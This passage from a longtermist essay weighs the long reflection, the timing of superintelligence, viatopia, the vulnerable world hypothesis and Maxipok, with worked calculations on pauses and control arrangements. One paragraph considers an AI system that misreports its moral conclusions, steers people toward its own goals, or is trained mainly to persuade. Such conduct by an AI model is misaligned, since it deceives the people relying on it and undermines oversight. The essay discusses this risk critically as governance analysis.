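The past moral progress that Ord relies on is weaker evidence than it looks. People judge history by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved toward them. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, people might now see the past as a slow advance toward authoritarian ideals. Where progress was real, it often happened because the victims of injustice could protest, strike and persuade. Chickens can't do this, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them every day. Digital minds couldn't do it either if their designers made them unable to complain,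 nor could people who will never exist because of a decision about population. Many of the questions left for a long reflection concern beings that can't advocate for themselves.

The main argument against convergence applies whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, they may demand things that most people find strange or unwelcome. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong automatically gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people might prefer not to find out what morality requires. If moral belief doesn't motivate by itself, people might learn the truth and ignore it, as many do when they accept that they ought to give more to charity.

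If there are no moral facts, people have to choose how to improve their own values, and they may choose differently. They must decide how to weigh intuition against simplicity and how far they are willing to move from their present views. Even two utilitarians, who agree that only total welfare matters, would need to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people with different starting points would answer all these questions the same way. They also suspect that many people would find more reflective versions of themselves alien and reject their advice, and they point to an essay by Joe Carlsmith for further discussion.

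A commenter on Dai's post doubts that reflection would reveal even one person's true values. The result might depend on accidents, such as whether the person read Western or Eastern philosophy first. The commenter gives the example of a student who wants to become a doctor to make her parents proud, trains for more than ten years, and discovers within a month of starting work that she hates it. Humanity could make a similar mistake about happiness. If people converted the whole universe into matter that does nothing but feel pleasure, nobody would be left to discover that they had wanted something else.

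Another commenter replies that the comparison assumes a hidden right answer. On some antirealist views, a person's values are whatever a process she endorses would produce, so the process can't get them wrong. But she may not know which process she endorses, which brings back much of the original problem. Either way, it is still safer to try unfamiliar ways of living on a small scale, and to begin with changes that almost nobody thinks wrong, such as ending poverty, than to pursue one theory to its limit.

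### Settling for a bargain

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people could reach an excellent future without agreeing on values. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human civilisation and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also share the same resources. If one group valued bliss and another wisdom, they could create a society whose members had both.

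Bargains like these are harder if each group wants unlimited resources for one very specific use. They also create opportunities for extortion. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless an animal lover handed over his resources. If suffering counts for more than happiness, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the good elsewhere. Unequal power is another danger, because a small ruling group may not contain anyone with the right moral view, and a majority could ban something that only a minority understands to be valuable.

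These arguments led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from below 1% of what it could be to 5–10%. The figure is a personal judgement, but the reasoning behind it implies that a long reflection could succeed without producing a consensus, if some people reached good values, kept enough power to bargain with, and lived under rules that prevented extortion. For an endgame, the distribution of power at the end of the reflection therefore matters as much as the quality of the philosophy.

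### Whether AI could shorten the reflection

The long reflection may not need ten thousand years if machines can do the thinking. Stocker cites an estimate that all the humans who have ever lived have together performed about 10^36 mental operations, while a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 every second. If moral philosophy required only computing power, such a machine might complete the reflection in a few days. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly expect that advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought.

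A reflection lasting a few years would avoid much of the difficulty of restraining rivals for millennia. But it would probably depend on systems far more capable than humans, and in Ord's version those are among the first things humanity should postpone. Stocker similarly points out that people could set themselves on the path to a dystopia while still building his planet-sized computer. Narrower tools might speed up research without this risk, though nobody knows by how much.

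Trusting an AI system's moral reasoning would require that it reported its real conclusions and didn't steer people toward some goal of its own. It would also have to be good at philosophy, which is hard to verify. A mathematician can check a proof step by step even if she could never have found it, but moral arguments have no such test, so finding one convincing doesn't show that it is correct. If developers trained a system to produce moral arguments that people approve of, they might mostly be training it to persuade.

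Developers could test a system on questions that history seems to have settled. For instance, they could train it only on texts written before the abolition of slavery and see whether it came to condemn slavery. Success would be encouraging, but it would show only that the system could reach conclusions people already accept, and the long reflection is for questions on which everyone may be wrong. Developers could also compare systems that separate teams had trained in different ways. Agreement among the systems would be good evidence only if they didn't share the same errors, and they probably would if they had all learned from the same human writing.

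AI would be easier to trust with the parts of moral disagreement that people can check. Two people who disagree about a law may differ only about its effects, or one may have made a reasoning mistake that is obvious once pointed out. Moorhouse and MacAskill think AI is well suited to clearing up disputes like these. That would make the remaining disagreements clearer, but wouldn't necessarily end them.

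Finally, people would have to want the answers. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook, and most people might similarly ask AI systems only how to get more of what they already value. AI systems also couldn't always explain their conclusions quickly. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Even if AI systems reached their conclusions in days, it might take generations of public argument before enough people understood them to act on them freely. If people instead deferred to conclusions they didn't understand, they might be unable to reverse that choice.

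### Whether the world could wait

Hanson (2021) objects in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that irreversible change is an ordinary part of life. Many people make small choices that influence one another, and within a few decades these add up to changes so broad that reversing them would take enormous resources. Preventing such change for centuries would take a world government far stronger and more intrusive than the coordination needed to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People who grew up under it might come to see a static world as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to do so, and the reflection might last forever.

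Ord calls this an attack on a straw man, since neither he nor MacAskill proposed to stop all change. His reply leaves a government with much less to police, but somebody would still have to police it for just as long. Preventing anyone from building superintelligence for thousands of years would by itself be an extraordinary achievement. People might also lose the ability to reflect even though none of their choices looked radical, if they gradually came to rely on AI systems to settle their disputes and raise their children. Hanson's worry about how the reflection would end applies even if the reflection forbids very little.

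Other critics fear that people would reason less well in a world without growth or competition. In war and commerce, groups suffer for misunderstanding how the world works. Without that pressure, ideas may spread because they are enjoyable, signal loyalty or shame those who disagree. In an economy that doesn't grow, one person can gain only if another loses, so people use moral arguments to fight for a larger share. These critics would rather have reflection, economic growth and space settlement happen at the same time.

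The objection is strong against a complete standstill, but Ord's version lets the economy and most technology keep advancing. MacAskill also wants a variety of cultures and fairly free migration during the reflection, so that people can compare societies by living in them. Migration is imperfect evidence of moral insight, since a society may be pleasant only because it lives off its neighbours. Success in war or trade is also poor evidence, as the long history of prosperous slave-owning states shows. Space settlement is the hardest activity to allow, since the first division of star systems might be permanent.

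Stocker's main objection is that humanity could not become safe enough to reflect without first making many of the choices it meant to postpone. Ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government or a single state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but people are supposed to reflect before deciding whether to accept either. MacAskill has suggested that people might enhance their intelligence before the reflection, but altering human nature is another choice they are supposed to postpone. Stocker also thinks that people taking part in a long reflection might defend whatever their society depended on, as Aristotle defended slavery.

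A supporter can answer that such choices differ in how much they settle. An inspection treaty that lapses unless its members renew it settles much less than a world state does, and humanity could choose the safeguards that are easiest to undo. This answer works only if a reversible safeguard is strong enough, which will not be true for every danger.

Stocker also doubts that anyone could maintain the agreement. Five hundred generations would have to give up benefits for people further from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids, and whoever broke the agreement and settled the galaxy first might gain enormously. Stocker concludes that if everyone knew this, the reflection would have no chance of being completed unless authoritarian institutions kept it from failing. That is too strong, because defectors gain nothing if others can detect their project and stop it early. Still, if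 each year brings a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody successfully breaks the agreement, it has a 90% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. A reflection that long would need enforcement that kept improving.

### What delay costs in resources and safety

The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies beyond the reach of any spacecraft, so a civilisation that waits will have fewer resources. The loss is slow. Ord has calculated that humanity has at most millions of years before it starts to lose appreciable fractions of its future. Suppose, for illustration, that a civilisation that waited a million years would steadily lose 1% of the resources within its reach. In 10,000 years it would lose about 0.01%. A reflection of that length would be worthwhile if it improved the expected value of the future by more than 0.01%.

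Existential risk during the wait could easily outweigh the loss of resources in the example. A risk of 0.1% per century adds up to about 9.5% over 10,000 years, nearly a thousand times that loss. Only the part of this risk that an earlier decision would have removed counts against waiting. Still, a world that is safe enough for ten centuries may not be safe enough for a reflection ten times as long. To keep the total risk below 1% over 10,000 years, the risk per century would have to stay below about 0.01%.

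### What delay costs people now alive

A more immediate harm of delay would fall on people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) analyses when to build it from the standpoint of people who already exist. He likens building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

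His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have on average 40 years left to live. If it works, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone is x, launching it increases life expectancy when

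(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the promised life extension. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let p be the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, the risk declines continuously at the rate s = −ln(1 − g). The delay that gives existing people the longest expected life is

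t* = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. The longer people wait, the safer the launch becomes, but each year about 2.5% of them die before it happens. It is best to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s), however high it was at the start. The table applies these formulas to several cases.

| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Delay if risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
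|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when initial risk is high and research progress is fairly slow, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. None of the delays in the table is close to a century.

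Bostrom adds that people who care less about distant years than near ones should generally wait longer, although this can reverse if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. People who would not gamble their remaining decades on a chance of centuries should also wait longer. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people, because they have more to gain and less to lose.

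In another version of the model, safety research can speed up once the first system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. The best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests during the pause give information about how dangerous the system is, developers should use the results to choose a launch date rather than fix it in advance.

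In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes the paper as a case for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, so he doubts that speed serves the interests of all existing people. Another objection is that the go/no-go model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the second, even though it slightly raises average life expectancy.

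Bostrom states that he leaves out the interests of future generations, and including them changes the best delay. Suppose the only aim is to reach a safe future, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes is 1 in 100,000 per year while humanity waits. That figure then replaces the 2.5% yearly death rate. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to about 73 years, by which time the launch risk is about 1 in 10,000. This supports a long pause in AI development, but not a reflection of thousands of years. The case for waiting that much longer depends on moral error, which the model doesn't include. In the model, a launch is successful if people survive, whatever values they then impose on the galaxy.

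The number of people who would die during a delay also depends on whether better medicine requires superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that other research will reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today. Ord's proposal to develop narrower tools first would be much easier to defend if those tools could slow ageing. If they can't, a long reflection would require everyone now alive to give up their best chance of a much longer life.

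Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong, some of which apply equally to a long reflection. Enforcement might push the world toward totalitarianism, or development might continue in secret. A temporary pause might also become permanent without anyone choosing that. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each generation of leaders may prefer to wait a few more decades and pass the same decision to the next. Competition would normally prevent this, so the danger is greatest under one dominant power or an international body with wide discretion, and a long reflection would probably need an institution of that kind.

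### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a more general aim, which he calls viatopia, meaning roughly "by way of this place". His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) uses the word for a stage that society passes through when it is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what such a future would contain. He compares it to a good education, which helps a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do with her life, and to high ground, which helps lost travellers see where they are. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia.

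MacAskill contrasts the idea with two rivals. One is to design an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias often look dystopian to later generations, and a modern one probably would too. The other is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. He thinks this is not enough for the transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems may arrive together and people will need a way to decide which matter most.

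The first half of his list adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who described "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too:

- plenty of material goods;
- advanced science and technology;
- enough cooperation to prevent war and other contests in which the losses outweigh the gains;
- the means to trade for mutual benefit;
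- a very small chance of catastrophe.

The second half consists of conditions that help a society steer toward good futures:

- a wide variety of futures remain possible;
- people are able and motivated to reflect on their values;
- better arguments and ideas win out over time in collective deliberation;
- decision-making helps people achieve what they value as fully as possible;
- these structures are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

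MacAskill calls the list provisional. Existential security corresponds most closely to very low catastrophic risk, and optionality to the variety of possible futures. The other conditions mostly concern the ability to steer the future.

Viatopia avoids Hanson's objection more easily than the long reflection does, because it doesn't require a standstill or a fixed period of waiting. It also includes growth and scientific progress, so people's thinking is less likely to lose touch with reality. Since superintelligence may already exist in a viatopia, people now alive need not lose the medical benefits that Bostrom describes. Groups with different values could also live together and trade without agreeing on a single purpose for civilisation.

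Stocker could still ask how a society would reach very low catastrophic risk without making irreversible choices. A society that reached viatopia after superintelligence would already have taken the risk of building it, while Ord's version of the long reflection was meant to postpone that risk until people could make it small. Dai's worry about human flaws is stronger here, because flawed people would have far greater power while they were still correcting themselves.

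The definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can confirm that a society is on track for a near-best future without some idea of what that future contains. In practice, the conditions have to serve as the test, and several of them are vague where precision matters most. One requires "better arguments" to win, for example, but people who disagree about ethics will also disagree about which arguments are better. The stability condition is the hardest to get right, because the structures must be strong enough to stop an ambitious ruler from ending the viatopia but still changeable enough for people to correct mistakes in their design.

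## When safety requires closing options

An arrangement that no ambitious ruler can overturn may also be impossible to repair. In a fairly safe world, people could keep their institutions flexible and accept a little instability in return. They might not have that choice if surviving some future technology required far more control than any free society has accepted.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

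Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no technology can be un-invented. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

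Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too, and governments could not have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, cities are destroyed and abandoned, and the survivors live with paid informants, police raids on private homes and summary execution for possessing banned materials.

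The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose;
- no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake;
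- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that the apocalyptic residual includes more than one person in a million. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people whom no punishment would deter. Changing people's motives would have to work on nearly all of them, so the more general solution is preventive policing, which catches people while they are still preparing an attack. But policing citizens does little about a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, and such policing may make war between states more likely. That danger requires global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement. Some dangers require both policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions,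 a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far preventive policing might go. Everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings in real time, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

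He doesn't recommend building it. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He doesn't say whether the benefits of such powers outweigh the dangers. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

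Bostrom also sets the threshold for devastation well below existential catastrophe, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could probably recover from many such disasters, but it might never be able to undo a permanent system of control built to prevent them. The hypothesis is therefore a better argument for strong temporary powers than for permanent ones, unless the technology threatens humanity's whole future.

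Temporary powers may still have to exist before anyone needs them. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how to use it for mass murder. A worldwide surveillance system takes years to build, so Bostrom considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He acknowledges that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. He adds that building the system carefully in calm times might still lower the risk of totalitarianism, if the alternative were building it recklessly in a panic.

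### Would the safeguards prevent the reflection?

In March 2020, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Ord about the plan in *The Precipice* to reach existential security first and reflect afterwards. The reader liked the plan but worried that the first phase could make the second impossible. Preventive policing and global governance might lead to permanent totalitarianism, or merely to extreme norms of caution that stifled free thought. AI might pose the same problem. If avoiding disastrously misaligned systems required choices that were hard to reverse, people would need some idea of what to value before they had reflected.

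Gertler announced that Ord would record his answers on video. In his comments on Dai's post, which were not a reply to this reader, Ord allows for a radical step during the reflection if it is unavoidable. Universal surveillance might be such a step, but he doesn't explain there how people would reflect well after taking it.

The reader's second worry is harder to answer than the first. A plan that ended in permanent tyranny would not have reached existential security, but a cautious and conformist society might have reached it and still be unable to discover its own moral errors. Bostrom expects that people who believe everything they say is recorded might become blander and more conventional, and that people with unpopular beliefs would lose the protection of anonymity. Moral criticism often starts with people whose views most of their neighbours reject, so surveillance could damage moral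 reflection long before any tyrant took control of it, even if the officers obeyed every rule.

### One guardian or many

Many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrating power during the dangerous period. It seems safer if only one or a few actors have the means to build a misaligned superintelligence or a catastrophic biological weapon than if many do. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), MacAskill accepts that this is a reasonable thought but rejects the conclusion. He thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral views and would still have them after reflecting.

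His doubts about world dictators also apply here. He thinks a single ruler would probably be ruthless, and would be less likely than most people to correct his own values because he would have no equals to argue with. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, notices a mild form of this isolation in organisations, where people who gain influence stop getting the criticism that used to improve their ideas.

MacAskill's first point applies even to a kind and thoughtful ruler. If there are many incompatible moral views and at most one is right, any particular person's view is probably wrong. Dividing power makes it more likely that someone with some power holds the right view and can argue or bargain for it, even though it doesn't make that view more common.

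MacAskill would rather have a coalition of democracies build superintelligence than a single country. Any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but several are unlikely to do so together. Suppose each of five democracies has an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian. The chance that all five do is about 0.03%, and the chance that a majority do is about 6%. Under these assumptions, a coalition whose AI obeys only a majority of its members is much safer from capture than a project run by one of them.

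But there is also a 67% chance that at least one of the five becomes authoritarian. If every member had its own copy of the system and could use it alone, the coalition would be more dangerous than a single country. Bostrom points out that when many actors can each take some action independently, the chance that at least one of them does approaches certainty as their number grows. Spreading power therefore makes the world safer if more people must agree before anyone acts, but more dangerous if more people can act alone.

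This removes part of the disagreement. The most dangerous systems could be kept in one guarded place, as supporters of concentration want, but used only if many governments approved. The difficulty would then be stopping whoever physically controlled the systems from ignoring the vote. The 6% figure is also optimistic, because the same war or economic crisis could turn several democracies authoritarian at once.

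### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb, which he calls Maxipok, for anyone who wants to do good impartially: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived under it, so it isn't an OK outcome. Maxipok gives no weight to differences between OK outcomes.

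In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that these differences can be decisive. They imagine that small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. Forming a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. Someone following Maxipok would choose the world government, but MacAskill and Assadi think this is the wrong choice.

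They divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x stands for taking the action, and b for a baseline in which one does nothing useful. The gain in expected value is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving future better. If the future without a world government is worth 100, the world government adds 0.01 × 100, or 1, through the first term and subtracts 5 through the second, for a net loss of 4.

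The example depends on the danger lasting only a century. If terrorists posed a 1% risk of extinction in every century, the total risk would reach about 5.9% after six centuries. If the future lasted much longer than that, a world government that permanently removed the risk would be the better choice, unless people could expect to find a defence with fewer drawbacks in the meantime.

### Whether futures fall into two groups

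Maxipok would still be good advice if the second term were always small. It would be small under an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Under this assumption, the possible values of the future form two clusters, one near zero and one at a very high level, with little in between, and nothing people do can put the future anywhere else. All that would matter then is which cluster the future ends up in.

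One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation would eventually improve until it was close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a stable world dictator could create almost any kind of society he wanted, and nothing guarantees that he would want a good one.

Another argument is that value has an upper limit. Few of us would trade a future with a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people and almost no suffering for a 99.9% risk of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better, which suggests that this future is already close to the limit. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since ten times as many tormented people seems about ten times as bad. If good outcomes have a limit and bad ones don't, the worst futures can vary enormously in value, so the values of possible futures no longer form two clusters. MacAskill and Assadi add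 that on this view even a minuscule chance of a hell that filled the roughly 10²² star systems of the accessible universe would make human survival bad on average. Someone who believed that would not want to follow Maxipok.

A third argument holds that any likely alternative is worth almost nothing compared with the best use of resources. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. Some people report rare experiences so good that they would give up years of ordinary life to have them, and more than half of the respondents in one survey rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as the next. But most people in MacAskill and Assadi's informal polls would not accept a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, though intuitions about such gambles may also reflect a fear of death or a lack of imagination.

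Even if the third argument is right, the future could have an intermediate value, because different groups could control different parts of it. If a tenth of the universe's resources went to the best possible use and the rest to things of no value, the future would be worth a tenth of the maximum. Giving people with better values a slightly larger share would then improve the future without preventing any catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of values should generally expect a spread with many intermediate futures. This would not hold if the best futures were far better if Dichotomy is true than if it is false, but they think comparing moral theories in that way gives too much weight to extreme views.

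A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the same argument, thinks Maxipok survives most of these objections. The commenter believes that most lock-ins that predictably worsen the long-run future leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. These lock-ins would therefore be existential catastrophes, and following Maxipok would already mean avoiding them. A universe divided equally between a good civilisation and a worthless one would be an exception. If the commenter is right, the dispute is about how common such exceptions are.

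### Why survival may leave most of the value unclaimed

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) separates the chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value from the expected value of the future if we do. MacAskill's example assumes an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one, figures close to his own views. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the surviving future as good as possible, without changing the risk, would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk.

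These figures describe the size of the possible gain, but not how easily anyone could achieve it. MacAskill considers this the best objection to his view, and because of it he isn't confident that improving the future should take priority over protecting it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill begin to defend the low figure of 10% in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), one of the essays in *Better Futures*. They use "eutopia" for a future at least 90% as good as the best feasible one. They argue against "easy eutopia", the view that a society would reach a eutopia in a wide variety of possible futures even without deliberately aiming for it. They compare reaching eutopia to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew is more likely to arrive if the island is large and close, if the ship navigates well, or if it can send out smaller boats so that not everyone needs to find the way. *No Easy Eutopia* is about the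 size of the island and concludes that the island is small. A world free of today's most obvious evils might seem like paradise to us but still be far worse than the best futures people could reach.

Once an endgame has made humanity safe, it needs to preserve options mainly if eutopia is hard to reach, because a safe arrangement that leaves its mistakes uncorrected may then lose most of what it was meant to protect. The commenter's objection can be raised again here in a different form, since a future worth less than 10% of the best feasible one sounds like a catastrophe. But Greaves's definition measures the loss against what people could expect beforehand, so such a future need not count as one. If the average surviving future is worth 10%, settling permanently for 10% causes no large loss in expected value, although it gives up any chance of doing better.

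### Comparing strict and looser control

A simple calculation can combine the two criteria. Let S be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and u the chance that people find and correct the arrangement's serious errors. A corrected future is worth 100, and a tolerable future with uncorrected errors is worth w. An existential catastrophe is worth 0. The expected value of the arrangement is

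S × (100u + w(1 − u)).

A permanent dystopia is already counted in 1 − S, so w describes a milder outcome, such as a comfortable society that never notices it mistreats its digital minds. Suppose strict control gives a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe but only a 30% chance of correcting errors, while looser control gives 85% and 60%.

| Arrangement | S | u | Value if w = 20 | Value if w = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
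| Strict control | 0.99 | 0.3 | 43.6 | 85.1 |
| Looser control | 0.85 | 0.6 | 57.8 | 78.2 |

Strict control is better than looser control only if w, the value of an uncorrected future, is above about 60. By the formula that MacAskill and Assadi use, moving from looser to strict control when w is 20 gains 9.5 by preventing catastrophes and loses 23.8 by leaving errors in place. When w is 80, the move gains 12.9 and loses 5.9.

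People who agree on every probability in the table could therefore still disagree about which arrangement to choose. Someone who thinks that any decent society is nearly as good as possible will set w close to 100, and the arrangement with the higher S will then almost always be better, as Maxipok implies. If an uncorrected future were instead worth almost nothing, it would itself count as an existential catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe would then be about 30% under strict control (0.99 × 0.3) and 51% under looser control (0.85 × 0.6), so following Maxipok would mean choosing looser control, which would again be right. Maxipok goes wrong between these extremes, when an uncorrected future is good enough to count as OK but much worse than it could have been.

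The figure of 0.99 is also optimistic for strict control, because it has to include the chance that the controllers themselves become permanent tyrants. If that chance were 10% on top of the other risks, S would fall to about 0.89, and strict control would be worth 76.6 when w is 80, slightly less than looser control. Supporters of strict control therefore need good evidence about the controllers as well as about the dangers that control is meant to prevent.

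### Safeguards that people can undo

Some designs try to keep most of the safety of strict control while making errors easier to correct. If one of them raised u from 0.3 to 0.5, it would improve on strict control as long as S stayed above about 0.95 when w is 80, or about 0.73 when w is 20. All the designs below could lower S, so whether each one is an improvement depends on how much it lowers S.

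MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties, particularly those on digital rights and space resources, should lapse unless governments reauthorise them. This prevents an early mistake from lasting just because nobody repeals it. But a safeguard could also lapse by accident while the danger remained. If a treaty needed renewal every twenty years and each renewal had a 2% chance of failing, the treaty would have a 64% chance of lapsing within a thousand years. A government could also threaten to block renewal to extract concessions, and rivals might secretly prepare for the day the treaty ended.

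Expiry also affects different rules differently. When a surveillance power expires, people regain freedoms they had before, but when a temporary ban on claiming star systems expires, someone may make a claim that lasts forever. MacAskill and Assadi support such a ban because it would give people time to think, but it would preserve the option only until it expired. One could let a surveillance power expire unless people decide to continue it, and keep a ban of this kind in force until people decide to end it.

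**Amendment rules.** In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill compares what he wants to the US Constitutional Convention, which locked in a process of deliberation that left room for experiment. The main choice in such a process is how many participants must agree to a change. Suppose nine governments vote once a decade on whether to repeal a safeguard. Each has a 70% chance of voting for repeal if the safeguard does more harm than good, and a 20% chance if it is sound.

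| Votes needed for repeal | Chance of repealing a harmful safeguard at one vote | Chance of repealing a sound safeguard at one vote | Chance of repealing a sound safeguard within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 2% | 86% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.03% | 3% |
| 9 of 9 | 4% | 0.00005% | 0.005% |

A simple majority corrects mistakes quickly but will probably abandon a good safeguard eventually. Requiring seven votes is much safer and still gives roughly an 85% chance of repealing a harmful safeguard within three votes. Under unanimity, it would take about 170 years for that chance to reach 50%. These figures assume that governments decide independently at every vote. But two or three governments that benefit from a harmful rule might oppose repeal every time, and an alliance could use a crisis to gather seven votes against a sound one.

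Bostrom discusses "structured transparency", in which a surveillance system operates only with permission from several independent bodies, and each official sees only the information they legitimately need. This would make it harder for one faction to seize the system, but it could also delay the response to an attack hours away. Suppose four bodies must all approve an emergency search, and each has an independent 95% chance of approving a justified request in time. Only 81% of justified searches would go ahead in time. If any three approvals were enough, the figure would rise to about 99%. But if each body also had an independent 10% chance of approving an abusive request, requiring three approvals instead of four would raise the chance of an abusive search going ahead from 0.01% to about 0.4%. Collusion between the bodies would make both arrangements more dangerous.

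The vulnerable world hypothesis supports only a limited kind of control. Bostrom says it justifies the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and to settle international conflicts in which failure would devastate civilisation. It gives no reason to police unpopular opinions or to make states agree about trade. The narrowest measures he mentions, such as background checks in certain laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, would leave most of life unaffected and be fairly easy to repeal.

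Agencies with narrow mandates would protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while. An agency with authority over DNA synthesis could do nothing about a weapon made from glass and batteries, and the weapon might be used before governments widened the agency's mandate. A general agency could respond sooner, but it would have to watch almost everything to find the few acts it was allowed to stop. Its cameras and software could be capable of far more than its legal mandate allowed, and a later government could change the law much faster than citizens could dismantle the equipment.

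## Four endgames judged by both criteria

Any endgame for AI needs someone to stop dangerous projects, and whoever can do that has powers that a later government could misuse. The four main proposals give these powers to different people. Five questions help to compare them:

- What lowers existential risk?
- What would keep it low for centuries?
- How is the arrangement most likely to fail?
- Which options does it close?
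- Who could later change course?

### A verified international halt

A halt lowers existential risk by preventing anyone from building a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it worldwide.

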